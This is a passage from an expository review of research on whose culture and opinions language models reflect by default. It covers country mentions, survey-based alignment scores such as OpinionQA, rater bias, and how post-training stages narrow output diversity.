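The American stories mostly follow a woman who returns to her small home town after stressful years in a big city. She learns that people are leaving, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings, so she organises a community event and decides to stay. In a Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten their traditions, and the main character revives the village with a festival of traditional dance. In the Norwegian stories, a forest spirit also warns that people and nature are out of balance. Rettberg and Wigers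 found that the stories contain almost no romance and that their conflicts end in reconciliation. In Israeli stories, for example, neighbours object to a friendship between a Jewish and an Arab character but accept it after a festival or a shared work of art.

National details vary, but they are often what an outsider would imagine. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines", although tall pine forests are unusual beside fjords. Many of the heroines are called Freya, a rare name in Norway today. The plot also nearly reverses that of Norway's best-known folktales, in which a boy called Askeladden leaves home, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

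Rettberg and Wigers point to Hallmark films, a series of American television romances, as a possible source. The heroine returned to her home town in 40% of 424 such films, according to a *New York Times* analysis they cite. But a model that simply copied these films would have kept the love story. The lack of romance and violence may instead come from filters that remove sexual or violent pages, or from post-training that discourages such content. Rettberg and Wigers think filtering and the averaging of many texts probably both contributed.

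Their description of the plot comes from close reading of stories from four countries and samples from others, so we don't know how many of the 11,800 stories fit it. They also had no human stories written to the same prompt. People asked to write a "potential Norwegian story" might also write about fjords and spirits, though 20 out of 50 would be unlikely to choose the same title.

### Countries that come up in answers about culture

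Many researchers expect a model's default culture to be American or British, because English dominates the training text. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT models often gave answers based on English-speaking cultures even when users asked in other languages, and attributed this to the same cause.

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) got different results in a larger study, *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* They wrote 1,320 questions about subjects such as festivals, etiquette, law and food. One asks which sacred texts people study, without saying where. They translated the questions into 24 languages, for a total of 31,680, and put them to eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Another model then listed the countries in each answer. It was right 98% of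 the time in a check of 264 answers by hand.

The language of the question had the largest effect. On average, 66% of answers named a country where that language is official. The figure was lowest for English, at 31%, and highest for Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, at 83%. This often matches what readers expect, since someone who asks about wedding customs in Hindi probably has Indian weddings in mind, but it is far from an even spread across countries.

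Among the remaining countries, Japan and the United States came up most often. Japan led in five of the eight models, the United States led in two, and they tied in one. The table shows how often answers mentioned each country, excluding questions asked in that country's official languages, alongside the amount of Common Crawl text in its main language.

| Country | Share of answers that mention it | Main language's share of Common Crawl |
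|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| United States | 3.9% | 44.8% |
| India | 1.9% | 0.2% (Hindi) |
| China | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| France | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Germany | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| Russia | 0.3% | 6.1% |

Russian and German each have more text than Japanese, yet Japan came up about 17 times as often as Russia and 6 times as often as Germany. The amount of text in a country's language poorly predicts how often that country comes up in models' output.

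Japan's lead over the United States is smaller than the study's title suggests. The Japanese average includes questions in English, and the American one does not. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan averages 4.5% and the United States 3.8%, and each is ahead in 11 languages. When the questions were in English, 27% of answers mentioned Japan and 19% mentioned the United States, which is the clearest evidence against the English-text explanation.

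English text could still be part of the reason, if it contains a lot about Japan. Americans seldom explain their own table manners to each other, but travel writers and bloggers explain Japanese ones at length. A model asked about customs might therefore answer with places whose customs English speakers write about. This would be another case of reporting bias, but the study did not test it.

Models gave more varied answers in languages with more text. They named an average of 157 different countries and regions when the questions were in English and 38 when they were in Amharic, which makes up about 0.003% of Common Crawl. Across the 24 languages, the rank correlation between amount of text and variety of answers was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this is because models tend to name places where the question's language is spoken, and a model that gives an Ethiopian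 answer to most Amharic questions has few answers left for other countries.

### When the preference for Japan appears

Much of Japan's prominence appears to come from instruction tuning rather than directly from the training text. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the 1,320 English questions. On average, the base models mentioned the United States in 299 answers, Japan in 148 and India in 146. The instruction-tuned versions mentioned the United States in 343, Japan in 341 and India in 92.

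The paper concludes that post-training sharply increased references to the two leading countries, Japan and the United States, but its figures support this only for Japan. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, while mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in four. Base models also gave no usable answer to 243 questions on average, compared with 13 for the instruction-tuned models. As a share of usable answers, Japan rose from 14% to 26%, while the United States fell from 28% to 26%.

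Post-training did not push every model towards the same countries. Mentions of China rose in the three models from the Chinese Qwen family, from 32–67 before post-training to 140–310 after it, but fell in the other five models. A developer's choice of post-training material may therefore favour its own country.

The American non-profit Ai2 also publishes versions of its OLMo models from partway through post-training, which made it possible to locate the change more precisely. The middle column of the table shows the models after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model trains on example answers.

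| Model | Base: Japan / US | After example answers: Japan / US | Final: Japan / US |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 / 97 | 130 / 520 | 163 / 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61 / 216 | 361 / 390 | 221 / 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35 / 186 | 395 / 212 | 478 / 171 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 35 / 186 | 453 / 213 | 386 / 289 |

The largest changes came during training on the example answers, and the later stages did not reverse them. The favoured country varied by model. The smaller OLMo 2 model came to strongly prefer the United States, while the OLMo 3 models came to prefer Japan. Cohere (2026), a Canadian AI company, tagged samples of popular training datasets for cultural content and also links the composition of post-training data to what it calls a "culture funnel".

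The comparison is imperfect because a base model needs a prompt that shows it how to answer. The researchers gave the base models four worked examples, two of which chose a country, and discarded any answer that repeated one of those countries. To check whether this format explained the difference, they gave the same prompt to three instruction-tuned OLMo models. Japan and the United States remained prominent, so the format was probably not the main cause.

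The base models mentioned the United States most, so the simple claim that defaults mirror the amount of English text fits them fairly well, but it does not explain why Japan caught up after post-training. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues suggest examining the example answers but did not do so. This would be feasible for OLMo, because Ai2 publishes its example answers, and counting how many mention Japan would be a good place to start.

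## Whose opinions a model gives when no identity is specified

A model asked whether the state should make guns harder to buy may give an opinion without being told whose opinion to give. These default answers are easier to check than invented patients, because pollsters have already asked real people thousands of similar questions and recorded their age, income, religion and politics. Researchers can give a model the same questions and see whose answers the model's most resemble. A resemblance does not prove that those people wrote the training text, since a model can reach similar answers in other ways.

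### How OpinionQA scores a model

Much of this research follows the method that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* with a test called OpinionQA. The test consists of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans, on subjects from guns and privacy to personal relationships. The researchers compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the public as a whole and with 60 overlapping groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 and over. For each question, they took these steps:

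1. They gave the model the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:", without describing any person.
2. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter as the next token. They set aside the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the others to add up to 100%.
3. They numbered the options in order and calculated the Wasserstein distance between the model's percentages and the people's. This is the smallest amount of movement that turns one set of percentages into the other, where moving everyone by one option counts as 1.
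4. They converted the distance *W* into a score, 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of options.

The average over all questions is the model's alignment with that group. A score of 1 means the percentages match exactly, and 0 means the model's answers and the group's answers are at opposite ends of every scale.

Suppose 40% of people say that easy access to guns contributes "a great deal" to gun violence, 30% say "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all", while a model always answers "a fair amount". Matching the model's answers would mean moving 40% of people by one option, another 20% by one and 10% by two. The distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the score is 1 − 0.8/3, or 0.73. The table compares this model with three others.

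| Model's answers | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, like the public | 0 | 1 |
| 25% for each option | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always "a great deal" | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The researchers chose this distance because it takes the order of the options into account. If everyone chose "a great deal", a model that chose "a fair amount" would be less wrong than one that chose "not at all". But a model that ignores the question can score higher than it deserves. Here, picking an option at random scores higher than always giving the public's most common answer.

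### Which Americans the models matched

All 60 groups, even the least typical, were closer to the general public in their opinions than any of the nine models. Most of the models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Developers intended post-training to bring models closer to people, but it made OpenAI's models less representative.

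The base models from both companies resembled people with lower incomes, moderate politics and a Protestant or Roman Catholic faith. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes who were not religious, or who followed a religion other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. AI21's instruction-tuned model stayed close to the base models' pattern. Every model was a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and frequent worshippers.

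Santurkar and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's models had taken on the views of the workers who rated their answers during post-training. OpenAI had reported that these workers were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated, and that almost none were 65 or over. The explanation is plausible, but the study could not test it because it did not vary the workers. The models that were most liberal overall still gave conservative answers about religion.

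These results are dated, since the newest of the nine models, text-davinci-003, came out before GPT-4. The finding that base models resembled people with low incomes was also odd. People who publish online tend to be better educated and better off than average, and the quality filters of the time favoured writing from richer places, so a base model that reflected its writers should have resembled people with high incomes.

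### Comparisons between countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic project. They tested one of Anthropic's instruction-tuned models, using a score that ignores the order of the options.

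The model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but on some questions they still differed widely from the answers people gave there. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of people in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose it. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, "morally unacceptable" made up 0.8% of the model's answers, compared with about 31% of people's answers in both the United States and Russia. Most of the model's answers were that it depends on the situation.

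Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of Russians, Chinese people or Turks. Even in Russian, the answers stayed closer to those from the United States, Canada and parts of Europe. Durmus and colleagues attribute the Western lean to training text that was mostly English and ratings that came mostly from North Americans. To their surprise, the amount of training on those ratings made little difference to whose opinions the model resembled.

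Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, objected to researchers comparing models with "humans" without specifying which humans. They gave the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models, collected 1,000 answers to each question, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster of countries that included Canada, New Zealand, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

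Atari and colleagues also measured the model's resemblance to each nation by correlating its answers with people's average answers. Across the 49 nations for which an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States was available, the correlation between distance and resemblance was −0.70, so distance accounts for about half of the variation between these nations. Resemblance also rose with national wealth (0.85) and with the share of people online (0.69). They describe the model as WEIRD, a psychologists' acronym for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. On two of the main dimensions in the data, however, the model lay outside the range of all the human populations, so its answers were not simply Western ones.

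Atari and colleagues also asked the model to list ten ways "an average person" might complete the sentence "I am…", a task psychologists use to study how people see themselves. People in WEIRD societies tend to name personal traits, such as being athletic or hard-working, while people elsewhere more often name family ties and social roles. The model listed personal traits. Most people do not live in WEIRD societies, so the model was wrong about what most people would say.

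Recent models, like OpenAI's early ones, give answers closer to those of richer, more educated and less religious people. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, on 47 questions from the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel had answered in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model each question 20 times in English, took its most frequent answer and measured how far each person's answer was from it.

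The scores ran from 0 to 1, and the differences between groups were modest. The largest was between countries, with Swedes scoring 0.090 higher than Bulgarians, or about one point per question on a scale from 0 to 10. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, the worst-matched group. People who found it easiest to live on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest, and women scored 0.010 higher than men. On questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, the models either supported equal rights or refused to answer, which Wightman and colleagues think may explain the low scores of religious people.

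The gaps between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to give all countries roughly the same social make-up. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation between countries fell only from 0.032 to 0.029. Differences in the share of graduates or religious people, for example, therefore explain little of the gaps. Depending on the model, country and 15 personal characteristics together explained between 28% and 43% of the differences in how well individuals matched it, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

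Two results fit poorly with the idea that models give the opinions of people who write online. People in rural areas matched the models better than people in big cities did, and people who spent little or no time online matched them better than average. The heaviest internet users also matched better than average, perhaps because they wrote more of the training text, but that cannot explain the result for light users.

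Other recent tests also find a Western or individualist lean. In Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), a multilingual model's moral judgements matched survey answers best in WEIRD countries. In July 2026, *The Economist* gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey, according to an extract in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). Tunguz, a technology investor who wrote about the results, reports that most models fell in the half of the survey's cultural map that stresses self-expression and individualism, but were surprisingly far apart.

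The language of the question also affects a model's answers. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave four models 260 questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. Answers from different models in the same language were more alike than answers from the same model in different languages. This is compatible with the results for Russian and Turkish, because changing the language can change a model's answers a lot without bringing them closer to the views of the people who speak it.

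### Whether the resemblance comes from the order of the options

Many of these resemblances could have arisen without the model favouring anybody's opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models. This US Census Bureau survey asks about facts, such as a person's sex, income and health insurance. About 3.2 million people's answers from 2019 were available for comparison.

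The models strongly tended to choose whichever option was labeled A. In an example from the paper, the question is whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. When A is "yes", the model gives A a probability of 82% and B 11%. When A is "no", it gives A 80% and B 15%. After rescaling so that the two options total 100%, "yes" gets 88% when it is A and 16% when it is B, so the answer depends mostly on the label and hardly on the question. The average for "yes" is 52%, although most people would answer no.

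Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed this effect by averaging each model's answers over many orderings of the options. The base models then gave nearly equal probabilities to all the options, regardless of the question or the model's size. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but were still closer to equal probabilities than to the census. Even for GPT-4, the model whose answers were closest to people's, only 6 of the 25 answers were nearer to the census than to an even split.

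A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will seem to best represent whichever group is most evenly divided. In the example about guns, a model that gave each option 25% scored 0.83 against a public split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The same model would score 0.63 against a group split 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. It would appear to represent the public better than that group, even though it would give the same answers to any question with four options.

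Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Among the income, political and religious groups in the American polls, the most evenly divided were people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that the base models had seemed to represent. Among the age and marital status groups, people aged 65 and over and widowed people were the least evenly divided, and they had seemed to be the worst represented. This explains why base models seemed to represent people with low incomes, and it leaves little reason to treat that result as evidence about who wrote the training text.

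Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in a different order and reported that their findings held. That is a good check against a preference for the letter A, but it cannot rule out this explanation, because answers spread evenly across the options on average will most resemble those of evenly divided groups in any order.

The objection is weaker for instruction-tuned models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could also be an artefact, but in their own results three large instruction-tuned Llama models followed the pattern only after the options were reordered. Among models with more than 70 billion adjustable values, instruction tuning also brought answers closer to the census. A firm preference for one answer would also stay the same however the options were ordered, and text-davinci-003 often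 put over 99% of its probability on a single option for a given version of a question.

The results for countries rest on more varied evidence. Atari and colleagues correlated average answers across hundreds of questions. A model that spread its answers evenly across the options would average near the middle of every scale, so it would not resemble Americans much more than Ethiopians on that measure. A preference for certain positions in the list of options could still have distorted the result.

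Wightman and colleagues had the models write their answers freely instead of measuring the probabilities they assigned to answer letters. They also calculated the score of a model that always chose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never more than half the scale away from anyone's, so this strategy does well with people who avoid extremes. They concluded that middle answers did not explain their main findings but may have contributed, especially for Claude Opus 4.7 and one Mistral model, which often chose the middle. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score of the ten models, 0.745, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.581. That gap may therefore reflect Claude's tendency to choose the middle more than a better understanding of Europeans.

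A low score can also depend on how the researcher asks the questions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that most such studies make the model pick an option or a number, and reviews evidence that changes in phrasing and format significantly alter the answers. Chatbot users rarely offer lettered options, so even a sound questionnaire result may not hold in ordinary conversation.

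### Models as raters of other people's writing

Companies and researchers increasingly use models in place of people to judge whether a text is rude or offensive. Such judgements have no correct answer, so it matters whose judgement the model reproduces. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 openly published models with 971 people who had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments or the politeness of workplace emails. The data consisted of 7,210 texts and 43,402 ratings on five-point scales. The study used the same kind of score as OpinionQA, and its default prompts did not describe the rater.

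Averages would have hidden some of the disagreement. Four men and four women rated one angry comment about abortion laws. The men all chose one of two neighbouring points near the middle of the scale. Two of the women rated it not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one rated it very offensive. Both groups had the same average, and a model could match that average without agreeing with either group.

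The models' default ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Base models' similarity scores were 0.089 higher on average with White raters than with Black raters, and instruction-tuned models' scores were 0.047 higher. On a five-point scale, the gap for base models is equivalent to moving more than a third of the probability by one point. Every model was closer to people with a college degree than to people with only a high-school education. The models were about equally close to men and women, with average gaps below 0.01.

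Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, in their sixties, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest, aged 18 to 24. Post-training may therefore change whose judgement a model reproduces by default. Which age group a model matches also depends heavily on the task. In OpinionQA, all the models had matched older people poorly, but that test asked for opinions on public issues, and its scores were open to the problem of evenly divided groups.

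Occhipinti and colleagues checked for that problem. They kept the options in one order, but the models' ratings followed people's ratings (a correlation of 0.83) rather than the order of the letters. They also counted how often the model's most likely rating was the group's most common one, a measure that does not reward spread-out answers. In addition, they compared groups with equal numbers of raters per text. Instruction-tuned models and most base models still matched White raters more closely, although the gaps shrank.

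This makes the study better evidence of a default than OpinionQA, at least for these tasks. However, it covers only English, and each text had only about six ratings, so the figures for a single group on a single text are rough. The raters had also signed up for such work, and may differ from other people of the same age and race.

### Identities that change a reply least

Another way to look for a model's default identity is to add an identity to the prompt and measure how much the reply changes. If telling a model to speak as a middle-aged person hardly changes what it writes, it may have been writing as one already. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, tested GPT-4o mini and four small open models this way, using 100 invented situations in which a character called Alex talks to another called Blake. In one, Alex wants permission to present a project and Blake is a cautious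 supervisor. Each model wrote Blake's reply with and without a label such as "Hispanic" or "immigrant", and software measured how much the replies differed in meaning.

The table shows which label for Blake changed the replies least, and for how many of the five models.

| Characteristic | Label with the smallest effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | Able-bodied | 5 |
| Age | Middle-aged | 4 |
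| Nationality | Native-born | 4 |
| Religion | Atheist | 4 |
| Race | Caucasian | 3 |
| Politics | Centrist | 3 |
| Appearance | Average-looking | 3 |
| Gender | Male or female | 2 each |

Male and female tied for Blake, the character whose words the model was writing, although Tan and Lee describe the default persona as male. "Male" led only for Alex, the person Blake was addressing. The tie agrees fairly well with the finding that models show no gender default when they rate text. The result for religion also fits the earlier experiment, in which three of five models made most of their invented people agnostic.

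However, a small change does not necessarily mean that a label is the default. Writers seldom mention that somebody is able-bodied or average-looking, and these labels give a model little to work with, whereas one model began calling Alex "honey" and "kid" when Blake was old. The method may therefore identify the labels that carry the fewest stereotypes, which is related to being the default but not the same. GPT-4o also wrote the 100 situations, so they may already have suited the kind of person that models tend to imagine.

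### Whether a model should match the public

Whether developers should close the gap between a model's opinions and the public's is a separate question from how large the gap is. The case for closing it is partly about fairness. People increasingly ask models for information and advice, and other software uses them to moderate and select what people read. Wightman and colleagues warn that if models agree more with educated and wealthy people, using them everywhere could strengthen the values of already privileged people. Durmus and colleagues add that a model with one dominant view could make people's beliefs more alike. Neither study measured these effects on users.

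But the public holds prejudices and false beliefs, and a model that matched public opinion perfectly would repeat them. Santurkar and colleagues therefore called OpinionQA a probe and warned developers against treating its score as a target. A model also can't match everyone perfectly, because no single set of answers can agree with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

Another reason for a model not to copy the public is that some of the public's answers are wrong. In the US survey on vaccines, 4% of respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe. A model that reproduced the public's answers would give that reply to one user in 25, which would be useful to someone studying public opinion but harmful to a parent asking for advice. A good model could report the 4% when asked about the public, without itself disagreeing that vaccines are safe when asked about vaccines.

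Many questions about values have no such factual answer, and some people would judge a model's replies by a moral standard instead. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia measured how closely five models' answers matched the values of WEIRD countries and whether those answers conflicted with human rights principles. Measuring both is sensible because a model's answers could move closer to the views of a country's public by becoming less supportive of equal rights for women. A defender of representation could reply that somebody still has to decide which principles override the public's view and that, as Atari and colleagues point out, societies differ over what they consider harmful.

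A model that declines to take sides, as some often do, may still be choosing whose opinions to give. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of the time on the European survey, compared with 1% for DeepSeek V4. Santurkar and colleagues argue that any response to an opinion question, including a refusal, expresses an opinion. For example, someone who believes that equal rights are beyond dispute will not regard "it depends" as neutral. Choosing the middle of a scale is not clearly neutral either, because the people who wrote the options decided where the middle would be.

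*Clash of Languages* (2026) studied political neutrality across 14 topics and found that the point at which a model is neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Grouping the languages by their neutral points did not reproduce the usual division of the world into civilisations such as the Western and the Islamic. The median match was 0.03, where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. A company that tested its chatbot for balance only in English could therefore release one that is biased in other languages.

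*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen and colleagues, makes the disagreement easier to handle by distinguishing between presenting every reasonable view, adopting a particular view on request, and matching the spread of views in a population. For example, if the question is whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable, a student preparing a debate needs the main arguments on each side. A novelist may want the answer of one devout character, and a pollster wants about 31% of simulated Americans to call it unacceptable.

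Matching the spread of opinion makes little sense in a single private conversation, because the user would get an opinion picked at random and have no way of knowing how many people share it. Presenting several views suits that situation better, though someone still has to choose which views count as reasonable. Most of the tests described here would give a chatbot no credit for explaining every major position fairly and declining to choose, because they accept only one option or a set of probabilities as an answer.

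## How training after the first stage narrows the range of voices

Skewed output can come from post-training as well as from skewed training text. Post-training changes the probabilities that a base model learned, as when Japan drew level with the United States in models' answers about culture, and it can make a model favour something that was rare in all its training text. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces one example. When given little direction, current models tend to write stories with the same few names, places and jobs, including a lighthouse keeper called Elias. The name is uncommon in literature, on the web and even in post-training data. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data of OLMo 3, one of Ai2's open models, about 3,053 (3.8%) contain at least one of 11 such words. These stories make up less than a millionth of all the documents in the model's training,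 yet they strongly influence what it writes. The paper leaves open whether post-training makes models prefer the tamest stories available.

### Example answers, preferences and checkable rewards

Post-training often has three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, uses the same kind of penalty as the original training. Developers once relied heavily on people to write these answers, but other models now write many of them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that one version of OLMo 3 trained on about 2.3 million answers from just two models. If both of those models usually solve a problem in the same way, the new model gets the lowest penalty by usually solving it that way too.

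The second stage is preference training, in which raters compare answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices.

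Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that professional workforces supply these judgements for the most popular models, often through specialised data companies. AI models also supply some of them, but the proportions for the latest models are not public. As of 2026, no open model came with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer had collected it. Outsiders therefore know even less about whose preferences shaped a model than about who wrote its training text.

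Reward models can also exaggerate what raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested them on pairs of answers in which one had an artificially magnified feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. The reward models scored the magnified version higher more than 60% of the time, although people's preferences leaned slightly against such features.

Choosing more representative raters would not be enough, because raters can only choose between the answers they are shown. If both answers express the same outlook, a rater who disagrees with it cannot register that by picking one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models.

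In the third stage, software checks a model's answers to maths and coding problems, and training rewards the correct ones, which makes them more likely. This stage doesn't depend on raters' taste, but it can still narrow a model's range. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compared a model before and after this stage on problems from a maths competition. The later version did better with 16 attempts per problem, but the earlier version did better with 256. This suggests that training had made the usual methods more reliable and some rare but successful ones less likely.

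### How a reward can remove the minority answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the probabilities that best balance the reward against the penalty for moving away from the original model follow a simple rule:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives two answers equal probability, and 70% of raters prefer A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn such choices into rewards, A's reward is higher by ln(70/30), or 0.85. If β is 1, the trained model gives A 70% of the time, matching the raters' split. If β is 0.25, it gives A 97% of the time and B only 3%, though 30% of raters preferred B.

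Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also prefer familiar text, which narrows the output further. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and were rated equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability.

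To include this preference in the rule, Zhang and colleagues add α × ln(original probability) to the reward. When two answers are otherwise equally good, the result is

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, training squares the original probabilities and rescales them, so a 70 to 30 split becomes 84 to 16. Halving the temperature would have the same effect, but training makes the change part of the model. It also magnifies any skew from the training text. In the earlier example, the model said yes 62% of the time when only 38% of the public would. After this training, it would say yes 73% of the time.

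The ratings are evidence that raters prefer probable text, but they do not show that raters prefer it because it is familiar. One of two equally correct answers can still be clearer or better organised, and a base model may give clear writing a higher probability.

### Asking for a 70 to 30 split

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee put the correct percentages in the prompt, so the model did not need to have learned them from its training text. For example, they told GPT-4o in 200 separate calls, at a temperature of 1, to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%.

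They measured the error with total variation distance. For each option, this takes the difference between the two percentages, ignoring its sign, then adds up the differences and halves the total:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

If the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a model answers A 60% of the time, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. If the model always answers A, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the percentages to match. Unlike the Wasserstein distance in OpinionQA, it ignores the order of the options.

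| What the prompt requested | What GPT-4o answered | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | A every time | 0.30 |
| 50%, 30% and 20% for three options | The first option in 98% of calls | 0.48 |
| 1 half the time, 5 half the time | 1 every time | 0.50 |
| Each number from 1 to 5 equally often | The same number in 94% of calls | 0.74 |

When Jang, Kim and Lee swapped the target percentages for A and B, GPT-4o switched from always answering A to always answering B. It was responding to the instruction, but by giving the more probable answer every time. Raising the temperature could not fix this. For the 70 to 30 target, the model gave A about 2.5 million times the probability of B, so producing the right split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

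Another prompt had GPT-4o first choose a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to pick the answer, with any number below 0.7 meaning A. But every number it chose was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it still answered A every time. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

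Jang, Kim and Lee compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions to test whether post-training causes this. The table shows the average distance over five targets.

| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

All three base models also missed both uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30. The instruction-tuned Llama was an exception to the general pattern, coming within 0.02 of the 70 to 30 target while its base model missed by 0.15. Mistral's developers say its post-training used example answers without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the problem can appear without that kind of preference training.

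In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after training with rewards for checkable answers. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) also found that variety fell at every stage, using a different measure based on how predictable each new answer becomes after the previous ones. The researchers had specified these comparisons in advance.

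More training does not by itself reduce variety. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the instruction-tuned Qwen and was then trained on trillions more tokens that were not instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly lower, and so better, than the base model's 0.203.

The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models is imperfect because the base models received three worked examples and the others received none. Jang, Kim and Lee therefore ran another test with a fixed prompt, adding different fractions of the post-training changes to the base model's internal numbers. Qwen's distance rose from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them and 0.519 with 125% of them. The difference in prompts may therefore explain about a quarter of Qwen's original gap, and post-training the rest.

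The stage at which models lose variety depends on the training data. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage for three kinds of OLMo 3 model, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Checkable rewards | Variety left |
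|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think is the version that learned from two other models. Instruct began as a copy of Think taken after the first stage, then trained on example answers from a wider range of sources and regained some variety. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and lost very little variety. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always narrow the range of voices, and broader example answers can partly reverse the narrowing.

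Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. On one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the reduction in variety was among correct answers, and the rest came from making fewer mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the reduction was among correct answers. The Think and Instruct versions also wrote more uniform stories than the base model, but an AI judge preferred their stories in over 97% of comparisons. Returning to the base model would therefore bring back its mistakes and weaker stories along with its variety.

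### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

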